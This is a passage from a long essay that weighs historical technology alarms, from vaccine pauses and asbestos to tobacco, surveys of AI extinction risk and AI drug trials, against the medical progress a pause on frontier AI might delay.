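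In *Interrupting vaccination policies can greatly spread SARS-CoV-2* (2021), Faranda, Alberti and colleagues estimated the deaths a pause in vaccination would cause. They simulated the epidemics in Italy and France with and without 100,000 vaccinations a day.

| Scenario | Italy | France |
|---|---|---|
| Additional Covid deaths from a 3-day pause | 260 | 130 |
| From a 7-day pause | 790 | 160 |
| From a 14-day pause | 1,700 | 430 |
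| From stopping for 500 days | 9,000 | 1,200 |
| Clot deaths in 500 days of vaccination, if every case were fatal | 280 | 300 |

Even a short pause seems to do more harm than good here. Under the same worst-case assumption, three days without vaccination would have prevented about two deaths from clots in France. Giving twice as many doses afterwards would have only roughly halved the excess deaths.

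The simulation leaves out the other Covid vaccines, though, so pausing one vaccine stops all vaccination, when in reality people could switch. *Climbing the 'ladder of intrusiveness'* reports that Italy's four-day suspension led 20% of those with AstraZeneca appointments to refuse the vaccine, and that injections stayed low for weeks. But *Trust and COVID-19 vaccine hesitancy* cites a finding that many Italians took the Pfizer vaccine instead. The table's figures are therefore best read as upper estimates.

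*The impact of pausing the Oxford-AstraZeneca COVID-19 vaccine on uptake in Europe* (Jain and Lorgelly, 2022) looked for lasting damage to public confidence by comparing 19 countries that paused the vaccine with nine that didn't. The share of adults with a first dose of any Covid vaccine was only about half a percentage point lower after a pause, and the difference was not statistically significant. This result is not very reassuring, because the figures are also compatible with a drop of about six points. News of the pauses may also have worried people in the nine countries that kept using the vaccine.

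The fear was also partly justified. On April 7 the European agency concluded that the vaccine might well cause a rare clotting disorder. *Benefits and risks associated with different uses of the COVID-19 vaccine Vaxzevria*, a French modelling study, found that the benefits clearly exceeded the risks for people aged 55 and over, but that for young adults the risks were at least as large as the benefits. *A Quantitative Benefit–Risk Analysis of ChAdOx1 nCoV-19 Vaccine among People under 60* likewise found no clear benefit for Italians in their twenties. Many countries then restricted the vaccine to older people, which protected the young while letting those in most danger from Covid keep using it.

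### Stem cells

President Bush's limits on stem cell research applied only to federal funding, so they did not stop the research or block a finished treatment. As Jeffries notes in Freethink, California voted $3 billion for the field in 2004, and some scientists moved to Singapore or Britain. The estimated five-year delay applies to the first treatments given to people, and researchers would still have had to show that those treatments worked. In 2006 and 2007, scientists learned to make similar cells from adult tissue, which let them avoid part of the restriction.

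### Fear of a product and demands for evidence

The claim that panic kills fits these cases less well than its supporters suggest. Fear is clearest in the vaccine scares, but those caused fairly few documented deaths. The largest death tolls claimed for medicine come from the drug lag, which lasted because of rules that require evidence. Thalidomide frightened Congress into passing the 1962 law, but FDA reviewers can ask for another trial without being afraid of the drug.

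People also learn different amounts from the two kinds of delay. A drug trial shows whether the drug works, but parents who refused the whooping cough vaccine learned nothing that doctors couldn't already have told them. The AstraZeneca suspensions fall somewhere between, because alarm prompted them but regulators used the time to examine the cases.

Most proposals to slow AI resemble drug approval more than a vaccine scare. Amodei wants outside evaluators and a waiting period before companies use a much stronger model, and the Future of Life Institute's 2025 statement would require developers to show that superintelligence is safe. The whooping cough vaccine had been used for decades when parents turned against it, whereas superintelligence has no safety record. Yudkowsky's indefinite moratorium is different because developers could not end it by passing a test.

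Slowing AI could do serious harm even though it resembles drug approval. If Peltzman is even partly right, sensible-sounding rules can keep good products from patients for decades. The wait for AI could be much longer, because a drug company knows what its trial has to show, while researchers have no agreed test for whether a superintelligence is safe. A halt to training would also come earlier than an FDA review, during which companies can still work on their next drug. In that respect it is more like the stem cell limits, except that it would bind private laboratories too.

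Staff shortages can also cause delays. American law requires the FDA to decide on generic drugs, which are copies of medicines already in use, within 180 days. Mulligan reports that by 2015 the median approval took 42 months and thousands of applications were waiting. The extra wait made patients almost no safer. An AI regulator with too few evaluators could cause similar delays, even if its rules were good.

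Testing before release may still matter more for AI than for drugs. Merck could take Vioxx off the market after the drug had harmed tens of thousands of people, but Soares doesn't expect us to get a second try with superintelligence.

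## Are these cases typical?

People brought nuclear power, Golden Rice, DDT and slow drug approval into the debate because they already believed that caution had done harm in those cases. Even if every claimed death toll were right, these examples wouldn't show how often alarms about technology prove false. Someone who wanted to slow AI could draw up an equally long list of warnings that governments ignored. The European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (two volumes, 2001 and 2013) is largely such a list.

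### Asbestos, lead and tobacco

In 1898 Lucy Deane, one of Britain's first women factory inspectors, reported that asbestos dust had sharp, glass-like particles and was injuring workers' lungs. *Asbestos*, by Gee and Greenberg, describes how little was done in response. A year later a London doctor saw a sick asbestos worker of 33 who said that nine others from his workroom had died at about 30. The doctor told a government inquiry about him in 1906, but added that he had heard factories were now keeping the dust down. Nobody checked either statement, and the inquiry left asbestos off its list of industrial diseases.

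By 1918 American and Canadian insurers were refusing to cover asbestos workers. When British officials finally examined 363 asbestos workers, they found that a quarter had asbestosis, a lung disease. Among those with at least 20 years in the job, two-thirds had it. Britain introduced dust rules in 1931 but had brought only two prosecutions under them by 1968.

Delay was easier because mesothelioma, a cancer that asbestos causes, appears about 40 years after a person first breathes the dust. Whenever factories became cleaner, their owners could say that the sick had worked under the old conditions, and it took decades to find out whether the new conditions were safe.

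Warnings about leaded petrol came before most drivers had bought any. Needleman and Gee recount in *Lead in petrol 'makes the mind give way'* that in 1922 a chemist warned the US Public Health Service of a "serious menace to the public health". General Motors replied that the average street would probably have no detectable lead, but admitted it had no experimental data. About a dozen workers soon died making the additive. In 1925 the Yale physiologist Yandell Henderson predicted that lead poisoning would develop so gradually that nearly everyone would be using leaded petrol before the public noticed. He was right, and leaded petrol spread even though an alcohol additive would have worked as well.

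Tobacco is the deadliest of the three. Large studies in Britain and the United States linked smoking to lung cancer in 1950. The US Surgeon General accepted in 1964 that smoking was a cause, and estimated in 2014 that it had killed more than 20 million Americans since 1964.

| Product | Early warning | Main action | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asbestos | 1898 | British dust rules in 1931; British ban decided in 1998 | 250,000 to 400,000 deaths forecast in the European Union over 35 years |
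| Leaded petrol | 1922 | Phase-out from the 1970s | No agreed death toll; lasting damage to children's brains |
| Tobacco | 1950 | American warning labels in 1966; ban on broadcast advertising in 1971 | More than 20 million American deaths, 1964 to 2014 |

Like the eight million deaths blamed on opponents of Golden Rice, these totals count everyone who died, including people whom earlier action would not have saved. Many smokers would have kept smoking whatever governments did. A Dutch estimate for asbestos is more useful because it counts only the deaths that an earlier ban would have avoided. According to slides from CCCEP (2015), a British research center, a ban in 1965 instead of 1993 would have prevented 34,000 deaths in the Netherlands.

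The European Environment Agency also reverses Bastiat's point about unseen victims. It argues that the costs of prevention are usually tangible and immediate, while the harm from doing nothing is vaguer and comes later. Both points can be true, but a company that loses a product knows it at once and can lobby.

### Eighty-eight alleged false alarms

While preparing the 2001 volume, the agency's editors asked industry representatives for cases in which precaution had proved unnecessary, but received none they thought suitable. Hansen and Tickner (2013), in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, then looked for such cases. They collected 88 that other writers had called false alarms, mostly from a few books, and checked each against scientific reviews by bodies such as the World Health Organization.

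A case counted as a false alarm only if regulators had acted against a suspected risk and later evidence gave at least "high confidence" that the activity did not pose it. Hansen and Tickner defined high confidence as a probability of 67% or more. Only four cases qualified.

| Verdict | Cases | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| The risk was real | 28 | Damage to the ozone layer; DDT |
| The evidence is still uncertain | 32 | Genetically modified organisms; mobile phones |
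| No regulator acted | 11 | The measles-mumps-rubella (MMR) vaccine and autism |
| Critics considered only part of the risk | 7 | Nuclear power |
| Reducing one risk would have raised another | 6 | Nitrites in cured meat |
| False alarm | 4 | Saccharin; food irradiation; swine flu in 1976; a corn disease in 1971 |

Hansen and Tickner conclude that false alarms are "few and far between" compared with late responses. But their definition of a false alarm leaves out most of what Andreessen and Jeffries complain about, because it depends on whether a risk existed, not on whether restricting the technology did more harm than good. DDT harms wildlife, so it counts as a real risk even if cutting back on spraying houses killed people. Hansen and Tickner don't count nuclear power as a false alarm, partly because its defenders had ignored cost and radioactive waste, but they don't weigh either against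 coal smoke. They exclude the MMR scare because health agencies kept recommending the vaccine. The same test would exclude parents' fear of the whooping cough vaccine, which clearly helped cause Britain's epidemics of the disease in the 1970s.

The standard of proof also affects the count. It is hard to show that something is harmless, and 32 cases are classed as uncertain. If all 32 turned out to be harmless and regulators had acted on each, false alarms would outnumber real risks by 36 to 28. Some evidence has moved in that direction. In 2024 a review for the World Health Organization found no link between mobile phones and brain cancer. The European Environment Agency had itself warned of this hazard in 2007, 2009 and 2011.

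Cox (2007), in *Regulatory False Positives*, criticized an earlier version of the study for calling many uncertain risks real, for example by treating some statistical associations as proven causes and regulators' deliberately pessimistic assumptions as true values. Hansen and Tickner accept that other researchers might classify some cases differently, but stand by their main result.

Two of the four false alarms did not involve restrictions. In 1976 a soldier at an American base died of swine flu, and the government set out to vaccinate the entire population. About 40 million people were vaccinated, but the epidemic never came, and by mid-December officials had reports of 107 cases of a rare nerve disease, six of them fatal. In response to the corn disease, the government had farmers plant more corn than they needed. In both cases the government acted too fast, a kind of mistake that opponents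 of slowing AI rarely mention.

The 88 cases are a collection of complaints, not a random sample of all the rules that governments have made, so four out of 88 isn't the rate at which regulators raise false alarms. The review shows that many standard examples of panic involved a real danger, but it can't show that false alarms are rare.

### What the lists leave out

Suppose newspapers reported 1,000 alarms about technology over a century and 100 proved right. One writer could fill a book with true stories from the 900 false alarms, and another could do the same with whichever of the 100 justified warnings were ignored. A reader of either book could not tell that one alarm in ten was justified. The Pessimists Archive and *Late lessons from early warnings* share this defect, since both consist of cases chosen after their outcomes were known.

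A warning that works can also look like a false alarm. The United States had few thalidomide victims because one reviewer withheld approval, and without the birth defects in Europe, Americans might remember her as obstructive. In 1974 scientists warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), chemicals used in refrigerators and aerosols, could damage the ozone layer, and in 1987 governments agreed to limit them. Slides from CHE (2013), an environmental health network, cite a United Nations estimate that this prevented 20 million skin cancers and 130 million cataracts, in people who can't know they were spared. By 1994 a book that Hansen and Tickner cite already listed the ozone layer among exaggerated scares.

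The millennium bug is harder to classify. Programmers spent years correcting software that stored only the last two digits of the year, and little went wrong on January 1, 2000. The repairs prevented some failures, though many people now remember a panic over nothing. But countries that did much less also avoided disaster, so part of the alarm was probably excessive.

A third distortion affects only warnings of extinction. If one had come true, nobody would be alive to add it to a list. Every surviving civilization therefore finds that all past warnings of its own end were false, whether it was safe all along or very lucky. Survival is still some evidence of safety. Someone who lives through many rounds of Russian roulette has reason to suspect that the gun was empty, even though a dead player could never have concluded that it was loaded. But past survival is evidence about past dangers,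 and AI is a new one. The distortion doesn't apply to smaller disasters, because a war or an epidemic that killed a tenth of humanity would have left plenty of people to record it.

### Which alarms resemble this one

Doctors and moralists have raised alarms about new technologies without any serious argument that the technology would end the human race. In the 1890s, doctors warned women that cycling could give them "bicycle face", a permanently strained expression. Victorian physicians speculated that the jolting of trains drove passengers mad, and moralists worried about how novels affected young readers.

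Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* (2026) is skeptical of modern predictions of doom, but it finds no widespread fear before the First World War that technology would destroy civilization, even while railways and electric light were transforming cities. Most of the early alarms on Andreessen's list were therefore about much smaller harms. They are evidence that people exaggerate the effects of new habits and entertainments, but we can learn little from them about nuclear weapons or engineered pathogens, where specialists can explain in detail how millions of people would die.

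Counting only alarms of that sort creates a different problem, because there have been so few. Suppose each of n comparable alarms had the same chance of being right, and all of them proved false. With 95% confidence, someone could then rule out only chances higher than

1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For five false alarms the limit is 45%, and for 20 it is 14%. Getting it below 1% takes about 300 false alarms. Nobody can find 300 warnings of human extinction that came with a detailed mechanism, so reaching that number requires counting other kinds of panic again, such as those about bicycles.

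### Who gives the warning

The people behind an alarm may be a better guide to whether it is justified than the technology involved. Factory inspectors and doctors warned about asbestos, and insurers based financial decisions on the danger. Chemists and physiologists warned about leaded petrol while the companies selling it denied the danger. The alarm over the MMR vaccine, by contrast, began with a study of 12 children that much larger studies contradicted. In 2008 a man who had worked in nuclear medicine sued to stop the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, in case it made a black hole that swallowed the Earth. Physicists explained publicly why it couldn't, and specialists in the relevant fields agreed.

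Specialists can be wrong too. President Ford's scientific advisers voted unanimously for the swine flu campaign. A closer precedent for AI is the gene-splicing debate of 1974, when leading biologists asked their colleagues to suspend some experiments until they could agree on safety rules. The epidemics they feared never happened, and the American government later relaxed the rules.

Some people in the field share the alarm about AI, but not all do. Alexander notes that Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who both warn of catastrophe, shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honor, with Yann LeCun, who runs an AI company worth $3 billion and says he isn't worried. In September 2026 the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, warning of extinction. Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*, reported that Paul Christiano, formerly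 of OpenAI, also saw a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control very soon.

*Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, Anthropic's head of alignment, puts the risk at more than 10% within a decade, and that Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, puts it at about 50%, with no date. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly put it at 70% within three years if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown. These people chose to speak out, so their estimates are a poor guide to what the field as a whole believes.

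### What surveys of researchers find

Surveys reach people who would never write an open letter. The main ones asked about quite different outcomes:

| Survey | Outcome | Answers |
|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction or similarly permanent disempowerment | Median 5%, mean 16.2% |
| AI researchers, 2024 | The same | More than half said at least 10% |
| 272 AI experts, late 2025 | For each of 24 risks, a catastrophe such as a million deaths or $100 billion in losses by 2030 | More than 10% for 18 of the risks |
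| Expert panel, May and June 2026 | AI kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years, at some point before 2100 | Median 2% if progress is slow, 10% if it is rapid |

The 2025 figures come from *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026). They sound the most alarming but are the least informative about extinction, since one very expensive cyberattack could cross the threshold. The 2026 panel, in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), considered a much worse outcome, the deaths of more than 800 million people. In its rapid scenario, AI can match or surpass the best humans at both mental and physical tasks by 2030.

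Wording affects the answers. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* objects that asking researchers about extinction in this way already promotes the idea. The 2023 survey gives this objection some support. Another group of respondents gave a median of 10% for extinction or disempowerment through loss of control over AI. That is twice the figure for AI causing it in any way, even though the narrower outcome can't be more likely. AI Impacts, the group behind the survey, replies in its *FAQ* that misunderstandings have led people to underestimate how robust its method is.

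The choice of respondents affects the answers even more. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a survey of an audience at Harvard that had come to hear about the danger. Before the event began, the audience's average answer to nearly the same question was 50.5%, three times the researchers' average. Skill at forecasting may lower the estimates. In a 2022 tournament, people with outstanding forecasting records gave a median of 0.38% for AI causing extinction by 2100, while specialists gave 3%.

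Nobody has a track record of predicting extinctions, so these figures are not measurements like deaths per terawatt-hour. They still distinguish AI from the black-hole scare, in which the physicists were not worried. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a survey in which more than half of the AI researchers wanted to slow or stop the development of the most advanced systems.

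### A century of failed predictions

Those who trust the historical record can answer that eminent people with detailed arguments have been wrong about the end of the world before. Palladium describes several examples. In 1932 Stanley Baldwin, a former British prime minister, said bombers would wipe out European civilization in the next war. That war killed around 7% of Europeans, about the same share as the Thirty Years' War three centuries earlier. In 1950 the physicist Leo Szilard popularized the idea of cobalt bombs, which people came to fear would irradiate the whole planet. The zoologist Paul Ehrlich forecast mass starvation in the 1970s. In the 1980s scientists warned that soot from burning cities would cause a "nuclear winter", but smoke from the Gulf War oil fires did not rise as predicted, and smoke from Canadian wildfires in 2017 cleared faster than the models implied.

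Palladium concludes that the demand for technological apocalypses is much greater than the supply. It accepts that each prediction should be examined on its merits, but argues that modern societies seem to produce such beliefs whether or not the danger is real, so the popularity of belief in an AI apocalypse is weak evidence that one is coming.

Some of these predictions have not been tested, though, because there has been no nuclear war since 1945 and nobody built a cobalt bomb. People prevented other disasters by acting on the warnings. Palladium itself attributes cleaner air and rivers to equipment that most wealthy countries made compulsory in the 1970s. Baldwin was wrong about civilization but right that bombers would destroy cities. Ehrlich's forecast is the clearest failure, because the date he gave passed without the famines he described.

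Even taken at face value, the record counts against some forecasts about AI much more than others. Palladium's series includes about eight pre-AI predictions that civilization would end. If such predictions came true 70% of the time, the chance of eight failures in a row would be about one in 15,000; at 10%, it would be 43%. The series is therefore a good reason to distrust anyone who is nearly certain of doom, but it is consistent with the 5% or 10% chance that many AI researchers give.

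### What a fair record would need

To choose cases without knowing how they ended, a researcher could take every warning about a new technology that appeared in certain newspapers, medical journals and parliamentary debates in years fixed beforehand. For each warning, the record would need:

- what harm the person predicted, how large, by when, and on what conditions
- who gave the warning, what evidence they had at the time, and whether they stood to gain or lose money
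- what governments and companies did in response
- what harm followed, with separate categories for warnings that remain untested and for harms that people may have averted
- what benefits the restriction delayed, with a stated counterfactual

Researchers could reduce hindsight bias by having people judge the quality of the original evidence without knowing which technology was involved. They would also have to sort the warnings by severity, so that a hundred scares about reading habits didn't outweigh one about a pathogen.

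Nobody seems to have compiled such a record. It would contain too few warnings of extinction to give a probability for AI, and it could never include one that came true. But it could show whether warnings from people who build a technology come true more often than warnings from outsiders, and whether that holds when the builders would profit from the rules they propose.

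## How much medical progress would a slowdown forgo?

Matthew Barnett estimates that a ten-year pause would kill 680 million people. He assumes that advanced AI would soon stop nearly everyone from dying of disease or old age, as Bostrom does in his life-expectancy model. Many people who develop medicines expect far less from AI. If they are right, a slowdown would still lead to deaths, but fewer of them.

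### The delay cost as a calculation

About 62 million people die each year. Suppose AI will eventually prevent a share s of those deaths, and a slowdown moves the whole schedule of cures back by d years. The cost in lives is then

delay cost = s × d × 62 million

If s is 30% and d is half a year, 9.3 million people die who would otherwise have lived.

The formula ignores how long cures take to reach everyone. This can be decades, but a slower rollout spreads the deaths caused by a pause over more years without reducing them. Suppose one set of cures arrives in January 2030 and prevents 15% of deaths, and another arrives in January 2045 and prevents a further 15%. A half-year pause delays the first set to July 2030, and 4.65 million people die whom it would have saved. The pause also delays the second set to July 2045, which causes another 4.65 million deaths and again brings the total to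 9.3 million.

The formula is crude in other ways. It holds the number of deaths a year constant, and it counts the death of a 90-year-old who would have lived to 91 the same as the death of a child. It also leaves out illnesses that cause misery but rarely kill.

The value of d is usually smaller than the length of the pause, because researchers keep working with the tools they have. Let p be the length of the pause, v0 the speed of medical progress while it lasts, and v1 the speed that more capable AI would have made possible. Then

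d = p × (1 − v0/v1)

If researchers with existing tools work two-thirds as fast as they would have with the tools a pause holds back, cures are delayed by a third of the pause's length. A half-year pause would then delay cures by two months and lead to 3.1 million deaths. The table shows lives lost, in millions, under other assumptions.

| Share of deaths AI would eventually prevent | Half-year pause, all passed on | Half-year pause, a third passed on | Two-year pause, all passed on | Two-year pause, a third passed on |
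|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.6 | 0.5 | 6.2 | 2.1 |
| 15% | 4.7 | 1.6 | 18.6 | 6.2 |
| 30% | 9.3 | 3.1 | 37.2 | 12.4 |
| 100% | 31 | 10.3 | 124 | 41.3 |

Cancer kills almost 10 million people a year, so the gain in the 15% row is roughly what the world would get if AI cut cancer deaths by 95%. The gain in the 30% row is twice as large.

The two inputs are not independent. Someone who thinks that advanced AI will make medical research ten times as fast as it would be without AI, and that today's tools already make it twice as fast, should expect any pause to delay treatments by 80% of its length. The one-third figure fits a more modest forecast, that today's tools double the speed of research without AI and better ones would triple it. So it is hard to believe both that AI will soon cure nearly everything and that a pause would barely delay the cures, unless something other than AI limits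 how fast cures arrive.

### Amodei's compressed century

The most detailed case for a large s is Amodei's, from 2024. He imagined an AI smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, running as millions of copies, each working 10 to 100 times as fast as a person. He predicted that within 5 to 10 years of its arrival, biology would advance as far as human researchers alone would have taken it in 50 to 100 years. He expected this to bring prevention or treatment for nearly all natural infectious diseases, prevention of Alzheimer's, and a lifespan of about 150 years. He admitted that he had no rigorous way to draw up this list and that the details would almost certainly be wrong.

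He argues that roughly one major discovery a year drives more than half of all progress in biology. It is often a new way of measuring or altering living things, such as cheap genome sequencing or gene editing with CRISPR. He thinks a larger number of talented researchers could make such discoveries ten times as often. The same few people tend to make several of them, which suggests skill more than luck. Many also came later than they could have. Biologists had known about the bacterial defense system behind CRISPR since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to see that they could use it to edit genes. Since most of these discoveries don't depend on one another, many AI researchers could pursue them at the same time.

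He limits his estimate to a tenfold speedup because cells and animals take time to grow and some experiments can't start until others have produced results. He is very skeptical that anyone could fit a century of progress into one year.

He worries less about clinical trials than most drug developers do. He accepts that bureaucracy slows them, but thinks they take so long largely because most new drugs barely work. The average cancer drug adds a few months of life, and detecting so small a benefit takes a huge study. Detecting an effect a third as large takes about nine times as many patients. He argues that AI would find drugs that work much better, so companies could test each one in about a year.

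The argument that AI would speed up medical progress is more convincing for inventing research tools than for testing treatments in patients. CRISPR became a gene-editing tool in 2012, and regulators approved the first treatment based on it in late 2023. Covid vaccine trials gave quick results partly because so many unvaccinated volunteers caught the virus within months. A trial of a drug to prevent Alzheimer's would take much longer, however well the drug worked, because researchers would have to wait for enough people in the untreated group to fall ill.

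Amodei sees this problem in the case of aging, and hopes for biomarkers, early signs in the body that reliably predict what will happen later. David Shaywitz, who worked on biomarkers at the drug company Merck nearly two decades ago, recalls in *AI in Drug R&D* (2026) that it took a great deal of work before a team would trust one enough to cancel a project. He writes that persuading a regulator to accept one in place of the real outcome is much harder. Researchers first have to measure both the biomarker and the later outcome in enough patients, so validating a biomarker can itself take years.

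### How AI-designed drugs have done in trials

As of October 2026, no drug that AI had discovered or designed had full approval from the FDA, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker* (2026). It gives the FDA's own outline of the three phases of testing:

| Phase | People | Purpose | Usual length | Drugs that move on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 to 100 | Find a safe dose | Several months | About 70% |
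| 2 | Up to several hundred | See whether it seems to work | Several months to 2 years | About 33% |
| 3 | 300 to 3,000 | Compare it with the alternative | 1 to 4 years | About 25% to 30% |

So far AI has helped most in Phase 1. In *How well are AI-discovered drugs faring in the clinic?*, Bilodeau (2026) reports that the few AI drugs that have reached trials tend to do better in that phase than conventional ones, but the advantage may not last into later testing. Even if every drug passed Phase 1, only 43% more would get through all three phases than do now, whereas three times as many would if every drug passed Phase 2.

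Shaywitz and his co-authors reached a similar conclusion in *Nature Reviews Drug Discovery*. They modeled equal improvements in speed, cost and success rate at each stage of development, and found that raising the Phase 2 success rate would help most. Most AI work goes into finding molecules, because researchers have plenty of data for it. *AI is not yet driving drug development* (Primack and Rychlewski, 2026) reports that the scientists called AI's clinical impact "disappointingly limited", although venture capitalists have put more than $40 billion into AI drug companies this decade.

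The drug closest to approval is zasocitinib, a psoriasis pill from Japan's Takeda. AJMC (2025) reported that in its first Phase 3 results, about 30% of patients had completely clear skin after 16 weeks. In a later trial against a rival pill, the figures were 35% for zasocitinib and 14% for the rival, according to pharmaphorum's *FDA to decide on Takeda's psoriasis blockbuster hope in Q1* (2026). The FDA is due to decide in mid-March 2027.

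These are excellent results, but they are weak evidence about s, because psoriasis rarely kills anyone. It is also debatable whether AI discovered the drug. Nimbus, the company that discovered it, combined machine learning with physics-based simulations, and AIAIAI.FYI notes that there is no agreed standard for how much AI must contribute before a drug counts as AI-discovered.

Rentosertib matters more for the death toll because it treats idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, lung scarring that usually kills within a few years. In a 12-week trial, patients on the drug could breathe out an average of 98.4 milliliters more air than at the start, while patients on a placebo lost 20.3 milliliters, according to the vendor IntuitionLabs. The trial was too short to show whether the drug helps patients live longer. Its developer, Insilico Medicine, has registered another trial with 320 patients.

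Other candidates have disappointed. Verge Genomics used AI to identify a drug for ALS, a fatal nerve disease, but the drug did not advance beyond an early trial. Recursion tested a drug for a condition of the brain's blood vessels and found it safe but saw little evidence that it worked (Fortune, *The AI drug breakthrough is taking a long time to arrive*, 2025). In one count that IntuitionLabs cites, only eight AI drugs, or 6.8% of the total, had completed Phase 2.

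A cancer treatment from Moderna and Merck is a more hopeful example. The companies use AI to choose which features of each patient's tumor the treatment should target, and combine it with an existing medicine. They have announced that their Phase 3 trial met its goals for keeping patients free of recurrence. Primack and Rychlewski call this use of AI a decision about individual patients more than a new way of developing drugs. That is fair, but it doesn't reduce the benefit to patients who stay free of cancer.

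This record is weaker evidence about future AI than it looks, because a drug that finishes Phase 2 in 2026 usually began as a computer design several years earlier, when AI was far less capable. No trial has yet had time to test what 2026 models can do for medicine.

### Why biology is harder than chess or code

The more lasting objection is that some medical questions give AI little to learn from. Shaywitz argues that AI does best when it has plenty of relevant observations, a clear goal, and feedback that is quick, cheap and reliable. Predicting the shape of proteins met these conditions unusually well, because experimenters had spent decades working out protein structures and proteins fold in similar ways across very different species. Predicting whether a drug will help a patient with Alzheimer's meets hardly any of these conditions.

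Daphne Koller, who founded the AI drug company insitro, divides drug development into finding what causes a disease, making a drug that acts on the cause, and matching the drug to the right patients. Most of AI's visible progress has been in making drugs. Shaywitz quotes her comparing this to making keys, often for the wrong locks. Databases already list more than a million molecules that bind to something in the body, but companies have brought only a few thousand drugs to market.

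Koller expects AI to transform health eventually, but thinks people must first measure far more human biology. Even a very clever system can't find a cure in existing data if the data don't contain the cause of the disease. Ray Dogum, a trade editor, writes in *Top 12 AI Drug Discovery Signals Of 2026* (2026) that AI curing most diseases within ten years is "just not going to happen", because there is too much about biology that even a superintelligence could not extrapolate.

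Amodei has a partial answer. He describes a "virtual biologist" that chooses experiments, directs laboratory robots or human technicians, and invents new ways to measure cells, rather than software that only analyzes the data people give it. Such a system could collect the data that Koller says are missing. But it would still have to wait for cells to grow and for patients to get better or worse. His answer is therefore stronger against Dogum, who thinks the knowledge is out of reach, than against anyone who doubts only the ten-year timeline.

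### What AI already does

AI already helps patients in some hospitals. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers et al., 2026) reports a Swedish trial of about 106,000 women. Radiologists read some of the women's breast scans with AI support, while two radiologists read each of the other women's scans without it. Screening with AI caught 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% without it, without increasing false alarms. In interim results, AI also cut the radiologists' reading work by 44%.

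In the trial, cancers that doctors found between screenings were 12% less common with AI. This is the result most likely to matter for survival, but the difference was not statistically significant, and the trial doesn't show how many deaths AI prevented. Where radiologists are scarce, saving their time may help more women than better detection does. Hospitals could keep using the software during a pause in training more capable models, so the pause would hardly delay benefits like this one.

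The evidence from laboratories is less clear. For *AI in Science* (2026), Codreanu and colleagues surveyed 637 scientists in the United States and Britain, who said that AI saves them nearly seven hours a week on average. Almost half used it every day. But about 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, while about 25% said it had shrunk. The researchers, who included staff of Google and Google DeepMind, concluded that when AI speeds up the early stages of research, the bottleneck moves to testing and checking.

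These are scientists' own impressions, from many fields besides medicine. But one would expect a growing backlog if AI produces ideas faster than people can test them. Such a backlog matters a great deal when estimating the harm from delay, because slowing the supply of new ideas does less harm when researchers already have more than they can use.

### Trials, factories and access

If every drug spends eight years in testing, one that researchers discover six months late will reach patients six months late. The fact that a new drug takes ten years or more to reach patients therefore doesn't make a short pause harmless, though people often cite it as if it did.

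A pause in AI doesn't delay drug trials as long as there is a queue of drugs to test. Suppose hospitals can test 100 drugs a year and companies have 300 waiting. If AI supplies the next 100 half a year late, hospitals will still have plenty to test in the meantime.

ProMarket puts the cost of bringing one drug to market at roughly $2.6 billion and attributes most of it to trials and the failures in them, where AI has so far made almost no difference. The investor Bijan Salehizadeh told Primack and Rychlewski that he expects AI to help with statistics and regulatory paperwork. He doubts that it will do the hard part, which is enrolling and monitoring patients at hundreds or thousands of hospitals around the world.

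But the drugs in the queue are not equally promising. According to Koller's figures, just 37 biological targets, each with more than 50 drugs aimed at it, accounted for about a quarter of all drug-target pairings in the 2024 pipeline. Meanwhile, the number of new targets entering the pipeline each year fell sharply. If a more capable AI discovered the true cause of a disease, companies would surely test a drug aimed at that cause before another drug for a crowded target. A pause would then delay the best drugs by its full length, even though hospitals stayed busy testing others.

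Even after approval, some of the treatments on Amodei's list would be harder to produce in bulk than pills. Doctors make CAR-T therapies, for example, by removing a patient's immune cells and reprogramming them to attack a cancer. Drugs fitted to the genes of one person's tumor have a similar problem. Amodei expects AI to reduce the time and expertise needed, but the cures could not spread until there were factories and trained staff to make them.

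Amodei is also optimistic about access, and argues that medicines generally reach people once somebody has developed them. He adds that wiping out infectious disease everywhere depends on poverty and inequality as well as on science. For example, whooping cough was still killing hundreds of thousands of people a year in the early 2000s, decades after rich countries had made it rare with a cheap vaccine. People who would never get a treatment lose nothing when it comes late, so permanent gaps in access lower s. Gaps that close slowly leave the total unchanged and only move the deaths further into the future.

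In Bostrom's main model, the death rate drops as soon as superintelligence is launched. He expects the structure of his argument to hold if the rollout is more gradual. He is right about the size of the loss from a delay, provided that the treatments eventually reach people and would not have spent the length of the pause waiting in a queue anyway.

### Exempting medicine from a halt

A halt on frontier AI, meaning the most capable general systems, would not cover weaker systems or narrow medical ones. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) proposes an international moratorium on developing and deploying frontier systems until researchers are justifiably confident that they can proceed without risking catastrophe. (This is Peter Barnett of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, not Matthew Barnett, who opposes a pause.) Barnett and Scher still list slower benefits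 from AI among the drawbacks of their plan.

The loss of medical progress could be very large, because the moratorium's proponents think it might have to last for decades. With s at 30%, a 20-year halt would result in 372 million deaths if all the forgone progress would otherwise have reached patients, and 124 million if only a third would have. A good exemption would therefore save far more people during a long halt than during a six-month pause.

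The loss would depend largely on whether people could keep using existing models. If governments froze AI at the level it had reached, doctors and scientists would keep every tool they had. Emma Pierson, the AI professor who carries a cancer mutation, believes researchers have barely begun to use those tools, so progress might even keep speeding up for a while. But a moratorium that covers deployment could also force companies to withdraw their best existing models, which would immediately slow medical research.

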